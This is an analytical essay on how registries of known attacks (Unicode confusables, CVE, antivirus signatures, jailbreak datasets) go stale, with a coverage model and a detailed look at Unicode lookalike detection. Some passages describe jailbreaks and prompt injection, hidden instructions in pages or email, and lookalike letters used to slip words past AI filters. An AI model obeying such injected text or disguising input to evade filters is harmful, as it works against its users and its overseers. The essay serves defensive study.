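# Registries of known attacks: why they go out of date, and who should maintain them for AI

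## What a registry of known attacks does

A registry of known attacks is a maintained, curated list of attacks, weaknesses or attack patterns that other people rely on to defend their systems. Antivirus companies keep such lists, and so do the organisations that number software vulnerabilities. Since 2023 people have also collected prompts that make AI models break their rules. A simple example of a registry is a list of letters that look alike.

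Someone can open an account called "admin" on a website but type the *a* and the *i* as Cyrillic letters. The name looks like the administrator's, but a check for duplicate names won't flag it, because the Cyrillic а has a different code number (U+0430) from the Latin a (U+0061). *CWE-1007*, a page in a catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, illustrates this with four lines from a server log. The impostor produced three of them and the real administrator one, and nobody could tell which by looking. The code numbers don't show that the letters look alike, so a program that compares names will catch the impostor only if somebody has noticed the matching pair, recorded it in a list and shared the list.

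Revive Adserver, which makes advertising software, had to deal with this trick in November 2025. According to its advisory (Revive Adserver, 2025), anyone with permission to create users could choose a name that looked identical to an existing one, then trick an administrator into granting permissions to the wrong account. The developers had already fixed one version of the problem, but an outside researcher got around the fix in several ways, including lookalike letters, invisible spaces and a character that reverses the direction of text. Revive now allows only a small fixed set of characters in usernames, rather than adding to a list of banned ones.

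Revive's fix removes the need to keep a list of attacks, and it is probably the better approach where legitimate input is narrow. But it took away a wide choice of characters that Revive had intended as a feature, and such limits matter more when users need to type more varied input. A chatbot that accepted only approved sentences would be of little use.

### Measuring a registry

An entry is one record in a registry, such as a pair of lookalike letters or a vulnerability. Coverage is the share of attacks now in use that the entries match or describe. In *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names*, a developer who writes as paultendo compared letter shapes across 245 fonts and found a Georgian letter, ი, that moderately resembles a Latin *o* in four of them. Version 17 of the standard list of lookalikes didn't include that letter, so it wouldn't have covered a fake name that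 used it.

When software uses the entries to raise alarms, three error measures matter. The false negative rate is the share of attacks missed, the false positive rate is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, and precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. People often run the last two together, which is a costly mistake when attacks are rare. If *p* is the share of attacks in the traffic, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

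precision = *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR].

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a detector for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The detector missed 0.3% of attacks and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Their dataset has about one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, and at that ratio more than 99% of the alarms would be real. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about half the alarms would be false. In a million prompts, the detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 attacks and flag 999 of the 999,000 harmless prompts.

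Cadence is the interval between releases of a registry. Lag is the time from an attack's first use until its entry reaches the defender, and a short cadence does not guarantee a short lag. For example, Revive dated its advisory 26 November 2025. The vulnerability's official record appeared six days later, on 2 December, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55129 (GCVE-0-2025-55129)* (2025), a copy of the record with later additions on a Luxembourg incident-response centre's site. The US government's vulnerability database had its own copy about half an hour after the official record appeared. These delays do not include any time that passed between the discovery of the vulnerability and the advisory.

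Delays can also add up after a release. Version 18.0 of the Unicode Standard came out on 16 September 2026. ICU, a software library that many companies use to handle the world's languages, moved to it 41 days later, on 27 October (Unicode Consortium, *ICU 79 Released*, 2026). A company that gets its Unicode data through ICU must still update its own product after that.

### Four registries

The Unicode Consortium, a non-profit, publishes the standard that gives every character its code number. It also publishes security data, including a file of confusables, which are characters or strings that people can mistake by eye for one another. Each entry is a single line that maps a character to the one it resembles, such as Cyrillic с to Latin c. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) explains that the file is needed because people can confuse character sequences that machines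 easily tell apart. The Consortium maintains the file, and members of the public propose additions. *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, also from the Consortium, reports that part of a large backlog of proposals was processed for version 18. Programmers use the file in software that handles domain names, usernames or source code.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of publicly known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifying number, a short description, the affected product and versions, and links to further material. MITRE runs the programme under a US government contract that almost lapsed in April 2025, but it does not write most of the entries. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that MITRE authorises hundreds of organisations to assign numbers, and that many of these organisations are software vendors, government bodies or platforms that collect vulnerability reports from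 outside researchers. One such platform, HackerOne, assigned the number in the Revive case. Security teams use the records to find out what they need to patch, mostly through tools that read the list automatically. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which processes the CVE List every hour and adds its own analysis.

Antivirus software recognises known malware by stored patterns called signatures, which are usually written by the company that supplies the software. Microsoft, for example, publishes a change log of its definitions and has a page where people can submit suspicious files. Few users read the signatures. The program downloads and applies new ones, which Microsoft Defender does "daily or twice a day", according to *How does the Security intelligence updates for Microsoft Defender Antivirus* by the security company OPSWAT. The same updates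 add threats and adjust the detection logic.

A jailbreak dataset is the newest of the four and the least like an institution. Each entry is a prompt labelled as an attack or harmless, sometimes with a date. The collection by Piet and colleagues holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Many of the attacks came from JailbreakChat, a website where anyone could upload a prompt. The site listed prompts after brief vetting, and users voted on whether they worked. Other attacks came from an existing dataset whose labels the researchers had to correct by hand. The harmless prompts came from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Researchers and people who build detectors are the main users of jailbreak datasets.

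| Registry | Type of entry | Maintainer | Release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode confusables | A character and what it looks like | Unicode Consortium | About a year; version 18.0 in September 2026 |
| CVE List | A numbered record of one vulnerability | MITRE, with hundreds of numbering organisations | About 7 minutes |
| Microsoft Defender signatures | A pattern that identifies malware | Microsoft | Half a day to a day |
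| JailbreaksOverTime | A dated prompt, labelled attack or harmless | Piet and colleagues | No schedule; prompts end in December 2023 |

The CVE Program says it refreshes its downloadable files every seven minutes. That interval measures how quickly a finished record becomes available and doesn't include the time taken to write it.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and detectors

In a jailbreak the attacker is normally the person typing, whereas prompt injection targets the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. Someone who simply asks an assistant to summarise a page may end up with an assistant that follows the instructions of whoever wrote it. Attackers can also use lookalike and invisible characters in prompt injection. With version 18.0 the Unicode Consortium added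 recommendations for making certain invisible characters show up in text, citing research that attackers can use sequences of them against AI applications.

Jailbreaks are suited to a registry because many of them are reusable. Piet and colleagues split a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets round the model's training, and a payload, the harmful request itself. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with almost any payload, so people share it and a registry can record it. An exploit written for a single request may never appear again. Piet and colleagues think most jailbreaks in circulation were universal, which was a fair description of 2023. Their detection error rates hold for attacks that people wrote by hand, that fit in one message, and that were not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, could succeed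 considerably more often.

A developer can use the attacks in a registry to train either the model or a separate detector. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model so that it refuses harmful requests, and new jailbreaks can become new training examples. A detector is a separate program that checks the prompt before it reaches the model (or, in some designs, checks the model's answer) and decides whether to block it. Detectors are faster to update. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so according to Piet and colleagues its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a small classifier can be updated with new examples every week. They liken detectors to antivirus software for this reason. The comparison fits the updating, but their detector generalises from the entries instead of looking prompts up in a table, so it may stop a jailbreak that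 nobody has listed, and it may also block a harmless prompt that doesn't closely resemble any entry.

### Four jobs for one list

Defenders use registries to give attacks shared names, recognise them automatically, decide what to fix first and test defences. One list can serve more than one of these purposes, but each has different requirements.

CVE is best at naming flaws. KrebsOnSecurity quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, comparing it to the Dewey Decimal System, which libraries use to classify books. Revive classed its flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, while CISA classed it as improper handling of Unicode. A third category in MITRE's catalogue, the one with the fake "admin", arguably fits the lookalike letters better than either. These differences caused no trouble because everyone used the same CVE number. A good name is unique and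 permanent, and it can be useful before anyone fully understands the problem. But the Revive record contains nothing that a program could compare with an incoming username, so it is useless for recognising attacks, which nobody designed it to do.

To recognize an attack, software needs a pattern to match, and harmless traffic may match it too. Naming an attack doesn't raise this problem. paultendo counts 14 of the 26 lowercase Latin letters as having Cyrillic lookalikes, enough to spell "scope", "ocean" or "easy" entirely in Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium warns that its basic test for lookalikes is likely to flag many legitimate words in both alphabets. Its example is "circle". The Latin word is unremarkable in an address ending in .com, as is its Cyrillic lookalike under the Russian ending .рф, but a browser might reasonably warn the user when the Cyrillic version appears under .com. The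 registry entries are identical in all these cases, and only the context distinguishes the attack from the ordinary word.

Entries can also cause errors when someone uses them for a related task. Many programs normalise text, which means converting variant characters to a standard form before storing them. The confusables file correctly lists the old-fashioned long s (ſ) as looking like an *f*, but the character means *s*. A programmer who used the file to normalise text would turn "teſt" into "teft", because the entry records only the character's shape. paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, found 31 such conflicts between the file and a standard normalisation method. According to the same post, about 600 of the roughly 6,565 entries are useful to a site that normalises names before checking them for imitations of plain Latin letters and digits.

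Ranking conflicts more directly with naming, because an index of names should be complete, but every addition gives whoever does the patching a longer list to work through. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,223 CVE records published in November 2026, against 3,009 in November 2025. Of the November 2026 records, 7,995 were rated high or critical in severity, so a team fixing only those would still face nearly half the list. Other scores can help narrow it further. For the Revive flaw, CIRCL shows a medium severity of 5.4 out of 10, a note from CISA that a demonstration of the attack existed but that attackers could not automate it, and an estimated likelihood of exploitation lower than that of about 86% of scored vulnerabilities in October 2026. That estimate may be wrong the day after someone publishes a working attack, even though the flaw's name need never change. CISA also keeps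 a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which is a sensible place to start patching but cannot serve as a complete index.

Testing and recognition place different demands on a registry. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It has to stay fixed so that scores from different years are comparable, whereas a list used for recognition has to change as the attacks do. A signature is most valuable once every defender has it, but a test item loses much of its value when it is published that widely, because a developer may have trained the system on it and a good score might then reflect memory. The test also needs harmless items, since a detector that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. JailbreaksOverTime addresses some of these problems by including dates, which let Piet and colleagues train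 a detector on the first month of prompts and test it on the months that followed. Most of the jailbreak datasets they looked at lacked dates, so those datasets could not be split this way.

Unicode, CVE and the antivirus companies each have someone whose job is to maintain their list, though that person may be overstretched. JailbreakChat ran from early 2023 to 2024, and attacks continued after it stopped. What keeps a list like this useful as attackers invent new attacks, and who should maintain one for AI?

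## How fast a list falls behind: a simple model

A registry can go out of date even if every entry stays correct. JailbreakChat's prompts did not change after the site stopped in 2024, but attackers and AI developers kept working. How far a list falls behind in a year depends on how quickly new attacks replace old ones and how quickly its maintainers respond. A short calculation shows roughly how these combine.

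### Four causes of staleness

The most obvious cause is that people invent new attacks. Each attack that comes into use without an entry lowers coverage until someone adds it to the list.

Old attacks also stop working, usually because someone has fixed the target. A software company patches a flaw, or a developer trains a model to refuse a particular trick. The entry then catches nothing, though it can still raise false alarms. Coverage, the share of attacks in use that have entries, can fall even though no extra attacks get through. If 80 of the 100 attacks in use have entries and developers disable 40 of those 80, coverage falls from 80% to 67%, but the same 20 attacks get through.

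Entries that never match anything can make up nearly all of a list. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied a company with more than 300,000 employees and a list of about 14 million indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Over sixteen months, only 5,789 of the indicators, or about one in 2,400, turned up in the company's traffic. Many of the others may have described live attacks on somebody else, but this company gained nothing from watching for them. Old entries can often be dropped without missing many sightings. Watching each email indicator for 38 days instead of 724 would have caught 90% of the email sightings with about 5% of the monitoring. Users seem to want more pruning than they get. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber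 Threat Intelligence*, cite a survey in which 46% of respondents were unhappy that expired indicators stayed on their lists.

Coverage can also fall when a new release makes new attacks possible. A new version of Unicode may add characters that resemble existing ones, and a new AI model may have weaknesses that the previous one lacked. Coverage stays lower until somebody adds entries for these attacks. A new model can also make old entries obsolete if it resists prompts that worked on its predecessor. The dates of these releases are often known in advance, so a maintainer can prepare for them.

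Finally, attackers can read the list and avoid the attacks on it. Kodituwakku and colleagues note that attackers may change their methods in response to published intelligence. This lowers the list's coverage and leaves unused entries on it. The maintainer can't easily tell an entry that attackers are avoiding from one whose target has been fixed, and deleting the first kind would give attackers a reason to use that attack again.

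### Average coverage

Suppose that a share e^(−λ*a*) of the attacks in use today was already known *a* months ago, where λ is the rate at which attacks turn over. A list describes only half of the attacks in use when it is about 0.69/λ months old, which is the attacks' half-life.

Let *c* be the initial coverage, meaning the share of current attacks that a registry would cover if its entries reached defenders at once. Let *L* be the lag, leaving out any wait for the next release, and let *I* be the interval between releases. On release day the information in the registry is already *L* months old, so coverage is *c*·e^(−λ*L*). After another *s* months it is *L* + *s* months old, and coverage has fallen to *c*·e^(−λ(*L*+*s*)). The next release arrives when *s* reaches *I*. Averaging over the whole interval means integrating from *s* = 0 to *s* = *I* and dividing by *I*, which gives

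average coverage = *c* · e^(−λ*L*) · (1 − e^(−λ*I*)) / (λ*I*).

The last factor is a freshness formula from Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*. At Stanford, they kept copies of web pages, and their formula gives the share of copies that still match the originals if pages change at random, at a steady average rate, and a program revisits them at fixed intervals. The formula has no lag because the program fetched each page as it currently stood. A registry contains what its maintainers knew some time ago, so the model here also includes the factor e^(−λ*L*).

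In the table *c* is 1, so the maintainers miss attacks only because of delay. The half-lives are illustrative rather than measured. Ten years might suit lookalike letters, and three months might suit shared jailbreaks.

| Release interval and lag | Ten-year half-life | Three-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly release, six months' lag | 93% | 8% |
| Weekly release, six months' lag | 97% | 24% |
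| Yearly release, one week's lag | 96% | 32% |
| Weekly release, one week's lag | Almost 100% | 92% |

A yearly schedule is fine for slow-changing attacks, where much more work would raise coverage by only about seven percentage points. It is nearly useless for fast-changing attacks, because coverage starts at 25% on release day and falls below 2% by the next release. Speeding up only the releases or only the reviewing still leaves at least two-thirds of these attacks uncovered, so the maintainer has to speed up both.

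When the release interval is short compared with the half-life, average coverage is close to *c*·e^(−λ(*L*+*I*/2)). Cutting the lag by one month then raises coverage about as much as cutting the interval by two months. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that keeping 80% of copies fresh requires refreshing them about twice as often as the originals change. By the same formula, a registry with no lag would need a release roughly every two months to average 80% coverage if attacks had a three-month half-life.

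No release schedule can lift coverage above *c*, and *c* may be low. Kodituwakku and colleagues cite earlier work in which different providers' threat lists overlapped by no more than 4.5% on average. The low overlap is partly due to specialisation, but it also suggests that any single provider sees only a small share of the threats. If *c* were one half, even the weekly schedule would average only 46% coverage of the fast-changing attacks.

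### When reports arrive faster than people can review them

The lag, treated so far as fixed, depends in practice on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose *A* reports arrive each week and one reviewer can process *P* a week. If arrivals and review times are both random and the reviewer takes reports in order, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*P* − *A*) weeks. When a reviewer who can handle 100 reports a week receives 90, the average is a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. When the same reviewer receives 99, it is a full week.

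If *A* is larger than *P*, the average never settles. The backlog grows by *A* − *P* reports each week, and a report that arrives after *t* weeks waits about *t*(*A* − *P*)/*P* weeks for review. With 110 reports a week and capacity for 100, the backlog after a year is 520 reports and the wait is just over five weeks. For attacks with a three-month half-life, that wait alone reduces coverage by about a quarter. After two years the reduction is over 40%, and it keeps growing. Publishing more often would not help, since the missing entries are still waiting for review.

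This has already happened to the NVD. NIST (2026) reports adding details to about 42,000 CVE records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but the NVD still could not clear its backlog. That is about 3,500 records a month, while Epoch AI counts more than 12,000 new ones in every month since August 2026.

AI tools can increase the number of incoming reports and slow their review, which raises *A* and lowers *P*. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist, after which the project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. Reports then returned in large numbers and were much better, but the better reports take longer to assess, hours to days each, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Several people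 may also run the same tool and report the same flaw. AI could do some of the reviewing too, but it would have to speed up reviewing more than it speeds up reporting.

A maintainer who cannot review everything could keep the useful part of the registry current by reviewing the dangerous entries first, but much of the purpose of review is to find out which entries those are. They are probably a small share of the total. Attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a similar proportion for flaws that people found with AI's help, with confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061. Both counts come from VulnCheck, a security company, and omit attacks that nobody noticed.

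Cho and Garcia-Molina found that when capacity is scarce, it can be best to ignore whatever changes fastest. In one of their examples, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the program can make five visits a day. The best schedule never visits the fastest-changing page, because a fresh copy would be out of date almost immediately. Using rates of change from real websites, they estimated that visiting pages in proportion to how often they changed would keep 12% of the copies fresh, compared with 57% for visiting all pages equally often and 62% for the best schedule.

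I would be cautious about applying this to attacks.

The calculation counts every web page equally, but one family of attacks may do far more harm than another. Attackers would also notice which family the reviewers had abandoned and switch to it, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

### Why rare attacks make alarms unreliable

Coverage determines how many attacks get through, but whoever has to act on the alarms also cares about precision, the share of alarms that are real. Piet and colleagues' detector catches 99.7% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, about half of its alarms would be real. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would flag 9,990 harmless inputs in every million inputs, and only about 9% of its alarms would be real. For 90% of the alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless input in 9,000.

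Catching the last three attacks in every thousand would barely change these figures, but they depend heavily on how rare attacks are. If only one input in 10,000 were an attack, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks would fall back to 9% for the detector with the 0.1% false positive rate.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a site produces a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two break-ins. Even if the software caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Lowering the detection rate to 70% raises the share of false alarms only to about 42%, so false alarms are what limit the system. Axelsson also looked at research on operators in places like power stations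 and paper mills, and concluded that most people would have lost all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. There were no such experiments in computer security. A filter that blocks prompts automatically has no operator to lose faith in it, but its false alarms block users' harmless prompts.

A stale list also lowers precision, because the detector catches fewer attacks but raises just as many false alarms. Suppose a detector recognises only what is on its list and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless inputs, and again one input in 1,000 is an attack. About 48% of its alarms are real at the 92% coverage of the weekly schedule, compared with about 8% at the 8% coverage of the yearly schedule. A maintainer might broaden the patterns to catch newer variants, but broader patterns usually match more harmless inputs too, and at these ratios a small increase in the false positive rate can outweigh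 the extra catches.

### Where the assumptions fail

Cho and Garcia-Molina assumed that web pages change at random but at a steady rate. They tested this by visiting about 720,000 pages every day for four months in 1999, and the assumption fitted the data well. But web pages change regardless of who is copying them, whereas attackers imitate one another and react to defenders, so there is less reason to expect a steady rate of change in attacks.

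Attacks seem to come in bursts. In the data that Tostes and colleagues studied, indicators that appeared at all did so 154 times on average, but on fewer than three separate days. Kodituwakku and colleagues followed indicators for six critical vulnerabilities from 2023, using lists from 16 providers. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first indicators appeared about a month after the CVE record and made up 44% of the 149 addresses that providers eventually listed. Five days later, the lists included 98% of them. A defender who loaded the first batch and then waited a month for an update would have lacked more than half of the addresses for most of that month. Kodituwakku and colleagues compare the pattern to an epidemic, with a slow start, a surge and a long tail. However, they studied only six cases, and three of those began with more than two-thirds of their indicators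 already available. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a list can be acceptably complete on average and badly incomplete in a particular week.

The model doesn't require an exponential curve. If *S*(*a*) is the share of today's attacks that was known *a* months ago, average coverage is *c* times the average of *S* between *L* and *L* + *I*. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, analyse copied data under similarly irregular patterns of change. For a registry, the shape of *S* matters most when some attacks last much longer than others. If half of all attack traffic had a ten-year half-life and half had a three-month one, 74% of the traffic would still be of a known kind after three months. Fitting a single rate to that figure would predict 32% average coverage for yearly releases with a six-month lag, but the correct answer is 51%, because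 the durable half hardly changes. Measuring how a jailbreak detector decays over a few months, as Piet and colleagues did, therefore can't establish how well it will work after several years.

A few families may also account for most attacks. People share jailbreaks that work, so many attackers may be using the same one at once. If one family made up 60% of attacks, coverage could jump by 60 percentage points on the day the registry listed it, and drop almost as sharply when a new favourite replaced it. How quickly the maintainers list the popular attack would then matter much more than how many rare ones they collect.

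The model's most serious weakness is that attackers may read the list, which makes the rate of turnover depend on the releases themselves. Suppose half of all attackers check each release and switch to something unlisted the same day. The registry never covers them, and average coverage is half what the formula predicts, however often the maintainers publish. The registry may still be worth having, since those attackers must keep finding new attacks, and some will run out of ideas or patience. The difficulty varies a great deal, because there are only so many lookalike letters for imitating the name "admin" but far more ways to reword a jailbreak.

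Attackers may read an entry on a software vulnerability to learn how to exploit it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which shortens the time between disclosure and exploitation. Attacks that come after the entry is published count as covered, but anyone who has not installed the fix is still exposed to them.

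## How entries match attacks: Unicode's lookalike characters

Lookalike letters were the slow case in the model, where a yearly release with six months' lag still gave about 93% coverage. The Unicode Consortium's confusables file is a good check on that figure because it comes out once a year and its entries rarely stop being true. A Cyrillic а will resemble a Latin *a* for as long as people use both alphabets. The file's protection also depends on how programs apply the entries and how long suggested entries wait for review.

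### From a name to a skeleton

A website could compare each new username with every existing one, letter by letter, but this would be slow. The standard that goes with the file, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, has a quicker method. The program converts each name into a skeleton, in which a single representative stands in for each group of lookalikes. Two names count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. Davis and Suignard, who wrote most of the standard, define the conversion in four steps:

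1. Decompose the name, which means splitting a character such as é into a plain *e* and a separate accent.
2. Drop the characters that normally have no visible shape.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, which is the representative the file gives for it. A character without an entry is its own prototype.
4. Decompose the result again.

Their example of a fake name is "paypal" with the Cyrillic а in place of both *a*'s. The version in the table also has an invisible character in the middle, so that the second step has an effect.

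| Step | Impostor's name | Real name |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p, Cyrillic а, y, invisible character, p, Cyrillic а, l | paypal |
| Decompose | No change | No change |
| Drop invisible characters | p, Cyrillic а, y, p, Cyrillic а, l | No change |
| Replace with prototypes | paypal, all Latin | No change |
| Decompose again | No change | No change |

The skeletons match, so the site can refuse the name. The last step, decomposing, matters when the replacements include accents. It puts the accents in a standard order, so that an equals sign with one dot above and one below gives the same skeleton whichever dot is stored first. A prototype can be longer than the character it replaces, as when œ becomes *o* followed by *e*.

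Before any of this, the program puts the characters in the order a reader would see them, since Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. This also deals with the direction-reversing character that a researcher used against Revive. The program can skip this step for names with no right-to-left characters.

A site could stop the fake "paypal" without a list of lookalikes. Unicode records which script each character belongs to, so a program can reject any name that mixes Latin with Cyrillic, even if nobody has noticed that the letters look alike. But this rule misses "ѕсоре" written entirely in Cyrillic, and "Circ1e" with the digit 1, because digits belong to every script. The site needs the file to catch names like these.

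### Why the test flags too much

Characters that look alike must share a skeleton, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X must also count as looking like Z. Real resemblance doesn't work this way, because small differences add up along a chain, so the maintainers add the missing matches. For example, the Coptic letter ⲥ maps to Latin *c* by way of a Greek letter, ϲ, and a comment in the file records that step.

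That result seems reasonable, but others are odd. Turkish has a dotted *i* and a dotless *ı*. They look the same under an acute accent, which replaces the dot, so the file treats them as equivalent everywhere. The words *ılık* (lukewarm) and *ilik* (marrow) therefore have the same skeleton, though any Turkish reader can tell them apart.

Davis and Suignard accept that the test is sometimes too inclusive. They describe an alternative that measures how close two characters are, which would let a program ignore distant matches. They chose the simpler method because measuring closeness takes much more computation and more sophisticated data. A site with 100 million usernames can store one skeleton for each and check a new name with a single lookup. Closeness scores provide no single value to look up, so a straightforward program would have to compare the new name with all 100 million. The data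 would also grow, because scoring every pair among the roughly 6,565 characters listed before version 18 would take about 21.5 million scores, before allowing for differences between fonts.

Transitivity also saves the maintainers work. In 2026 they added 14 vertical strokes from various scripts, mostly dandas, which end sentences in many South Asian languages. People contributing language data to another Unicode project had sometimes mistakenly typed one of these strokes instead of the keyboard's vertical bar. Each new line maps one stroke to the bar, and together the 14 lines make 105 pairs confusable among the strokes and the bar.

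For usernames, the simple method still seems better. A Turkish user who wants *ılık* has a problem only if somebody has already taken *ilik*, and can then appeal or pick another name. The over-inclusion does more harm when a program checks whether a name has any possible lookalike, because many ordinary words have one.

### Who compiles the list

To find the first candidate pairs, Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts that picked out characters with identical shapes, and Davis later did the same for the fonts on Windows and the Macintosh. Volunteers at Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies gathered further lists, with help from native speakers of languages that use different writing systems. The compilers then examined the pairs in common fonts, especially those that operating systems use in their menus and windows. They removed a pair only if it was always distinct at ordinary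 sizes, so one common font in which the two characters looked alike was enough to keep it.

New versions follow the Unicode Standard's release schedule, which the Unicode Consortium (2025) describes as an annual September cycle. Substantive comments on version 18 had to arrive by 7 July 2026. Someone who reported a lookalike on 8 July would presumably have to wait about fourteen months, until version 19 in September 2027, even if the reviewers accepted the report at once.

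The Consortium also doesn't promise that existing entries will stay the same. A character's prototype can change between versions, so a site that stores skeletons has to recompute all of them when it updates. Two companies can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version.

A new entry may not protect names already registered on a site until the site recomputes their skeletons. In January 2026 the maintainers added the Lao vowel ແ, which looks like another vowel, ເ, typed twice. Suppose a shop in Vientiane registered a name containing ແ years ago, and the site stored a skeleton that kept the letter unchanged. An impostor now registers the same name with two ເ's in place of the ແ. Under the new file both names have the same skeleton, but the site compares the impostor's skeleton with the shop's old one and finds no match. Recomputing the skeletons may also reveal that two long-standing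 accounts are now confusable with each other, and someone has to decide what to do about them even though neither owner has done anything wrong.

### The 2026 revision

In May 2026 the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the confusables data for version 18, including the deletion of lines that had never had any effect. The Kelvin sign, for example, has its own code number but looks like an ordinary K. The first step of the algorithm converts it to an ordinary K, so the program never looks up the Kelvin sign in the file.

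Ken Lunde, who chairs the group for Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, noticed many such lines. Roozbeh Pournader, a member of the working group that maintains the file, then wrote a script to find them. *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* (Scherer and Hadley, 2026) prints the list in abbreviated form. Much of it falls in two ranges of Chinese characters that together span about a thousand code numbers. Removing the lines did not change which names count as confusable.

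Two of the deleted lines were misleading. They listed Ȧ as a lookalike of Å, in capitals and in lower case, so anyone reading the file would have thought it covered this pair. It didn't, because the algorithm splits both letters into an A and a mark, and the file has no entry that equates a dot with a ring. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of coverage.

Suggested entries can take years to reach a published version. David Corbett, whom the standard singles out for special thanks, sent in suggestions through a web form in 2018 and 2019. Pournader picked out the pairs in which the standard allows both characters in identifiers, such as usernames and domain names. He considers these the highest priority because an attacker can use them even on a site that follows the standard's advice. He also added a few related pairs, for a total of 23 entries. Scherer and Hadley report them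 as included in the data files in January 2026. Version 18 came out that September, more than six and a half years after even the most recent of Corbett's suggestions.

In the model, a lag of seven years instead of six months would cut average coverage from 93% to 59%, still assuming yearly releases and the illustrative ten-year half-life. The 59% estimate is probably too low for the file as a whole, because suggestions from a backlog are only the ones that had to wait. Many lookalikes have been in the file for years, including the Cyrillic letters that an attacker would probably try first. Still, the example shows that delay can be a serious problem even for a registry of slow-changing attacks.

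The working group dealt with the dead lines much faster. Pournader's list dates from 20 October 2025, and the group had updated the files by 16 January 2026, less than three months later. Reports from insiders may get attention sooner, but a script can also find dead lines with certainty, whereas a person has to judge each proposed lookalike. Few people are available to do this. Scherer and Hadley's report names twelve contributors and also covers line breaking, Egyptian hieroglyphs and the detection of web links.

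Some judgements also need knowledge that the group doesn't have. In *Request for review of CJK confusables*, Pournader (March 2026) asked Lunde's group to look at seven pairs because his own group lacked the expertise to review them thoroughly. Six of them match a Japanese phonetic character with a Chinese character or component, such as ヒ with 匕. A rule against mixing scripts wouldn't catch these, since ordinary Japanese mixes both kinds of character.

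Version 18 took in only part of the backlog, so other suggestions are presumably still waiting. In July, before the final release, the Unicode Consortium postponed a small script called Chisoi to version 19, so the maintainers had to remove its 40 characters from the security data.

Josh Hadley and Pournader replaced Davis and Suignard as editors for version 18, but the algorithm is the same as in version 17. The changes to the text are mostly clarifications and deletions. In version 17, Davis and Suignard wrote that collecting data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings was not currently a goal. These are strings meant to get past a checker, such as a spam filter, rather than to fool a reader. Version 18 drops that statement but doesn't make collecting such data a goal. Someone who swaps letters in a prompt to an AI model may likewise be trying to hide a word from a filter while keeping it readable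 to the model. The file may help to catch such prompts, but its compilers were looking for letters that fool people.

### Searching fonts for missing entries

A program can find lookalikes by drawing characters and comparing the images, instead of waiting for suggestions. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo did this for 12,555 characters that the available fonts could display. The program scored pairs by structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. Of 426,509 unlisted pairs of a Latin and a non-Latin character, 793 scored at least 0.7, another 34,522 scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and the remaining 92% scored lower. A companion scan found 248 unlisted pairs between scripts other than Latin.

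The whole Latin search made 2.9 million comparisons in fifteen and a half minutes. This weakens one of Davis and Suignard's reasons for avoiding a measure of closeness, because the data now takes little time to produce. The lookup problem remains, but a site could use skeletons to find possible matches and closeness scores to decide which of them deserve a warning.

The figure of 793 is not a reliable count of the entries missing from the file, because only 3.5% of the already listed pairs that paultendo scored reached the same threshold. If 0.7 were the correct definition of a lookalike, nearly everything on the Consortium's list would be wrong. Listed pairs were still about nineteen times as likely as unlisted ones to score that highly, which suggests that the curators mostly looked in the right places. Listed pairs probably score low partly because some are alike only in certain fonts,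 or only through a chain of other characters. An image score can also penalise a small difference in size or position that a hurried reader would miss. Finding out how many of the 793 pairs would fool people requires showing the pairs to people.

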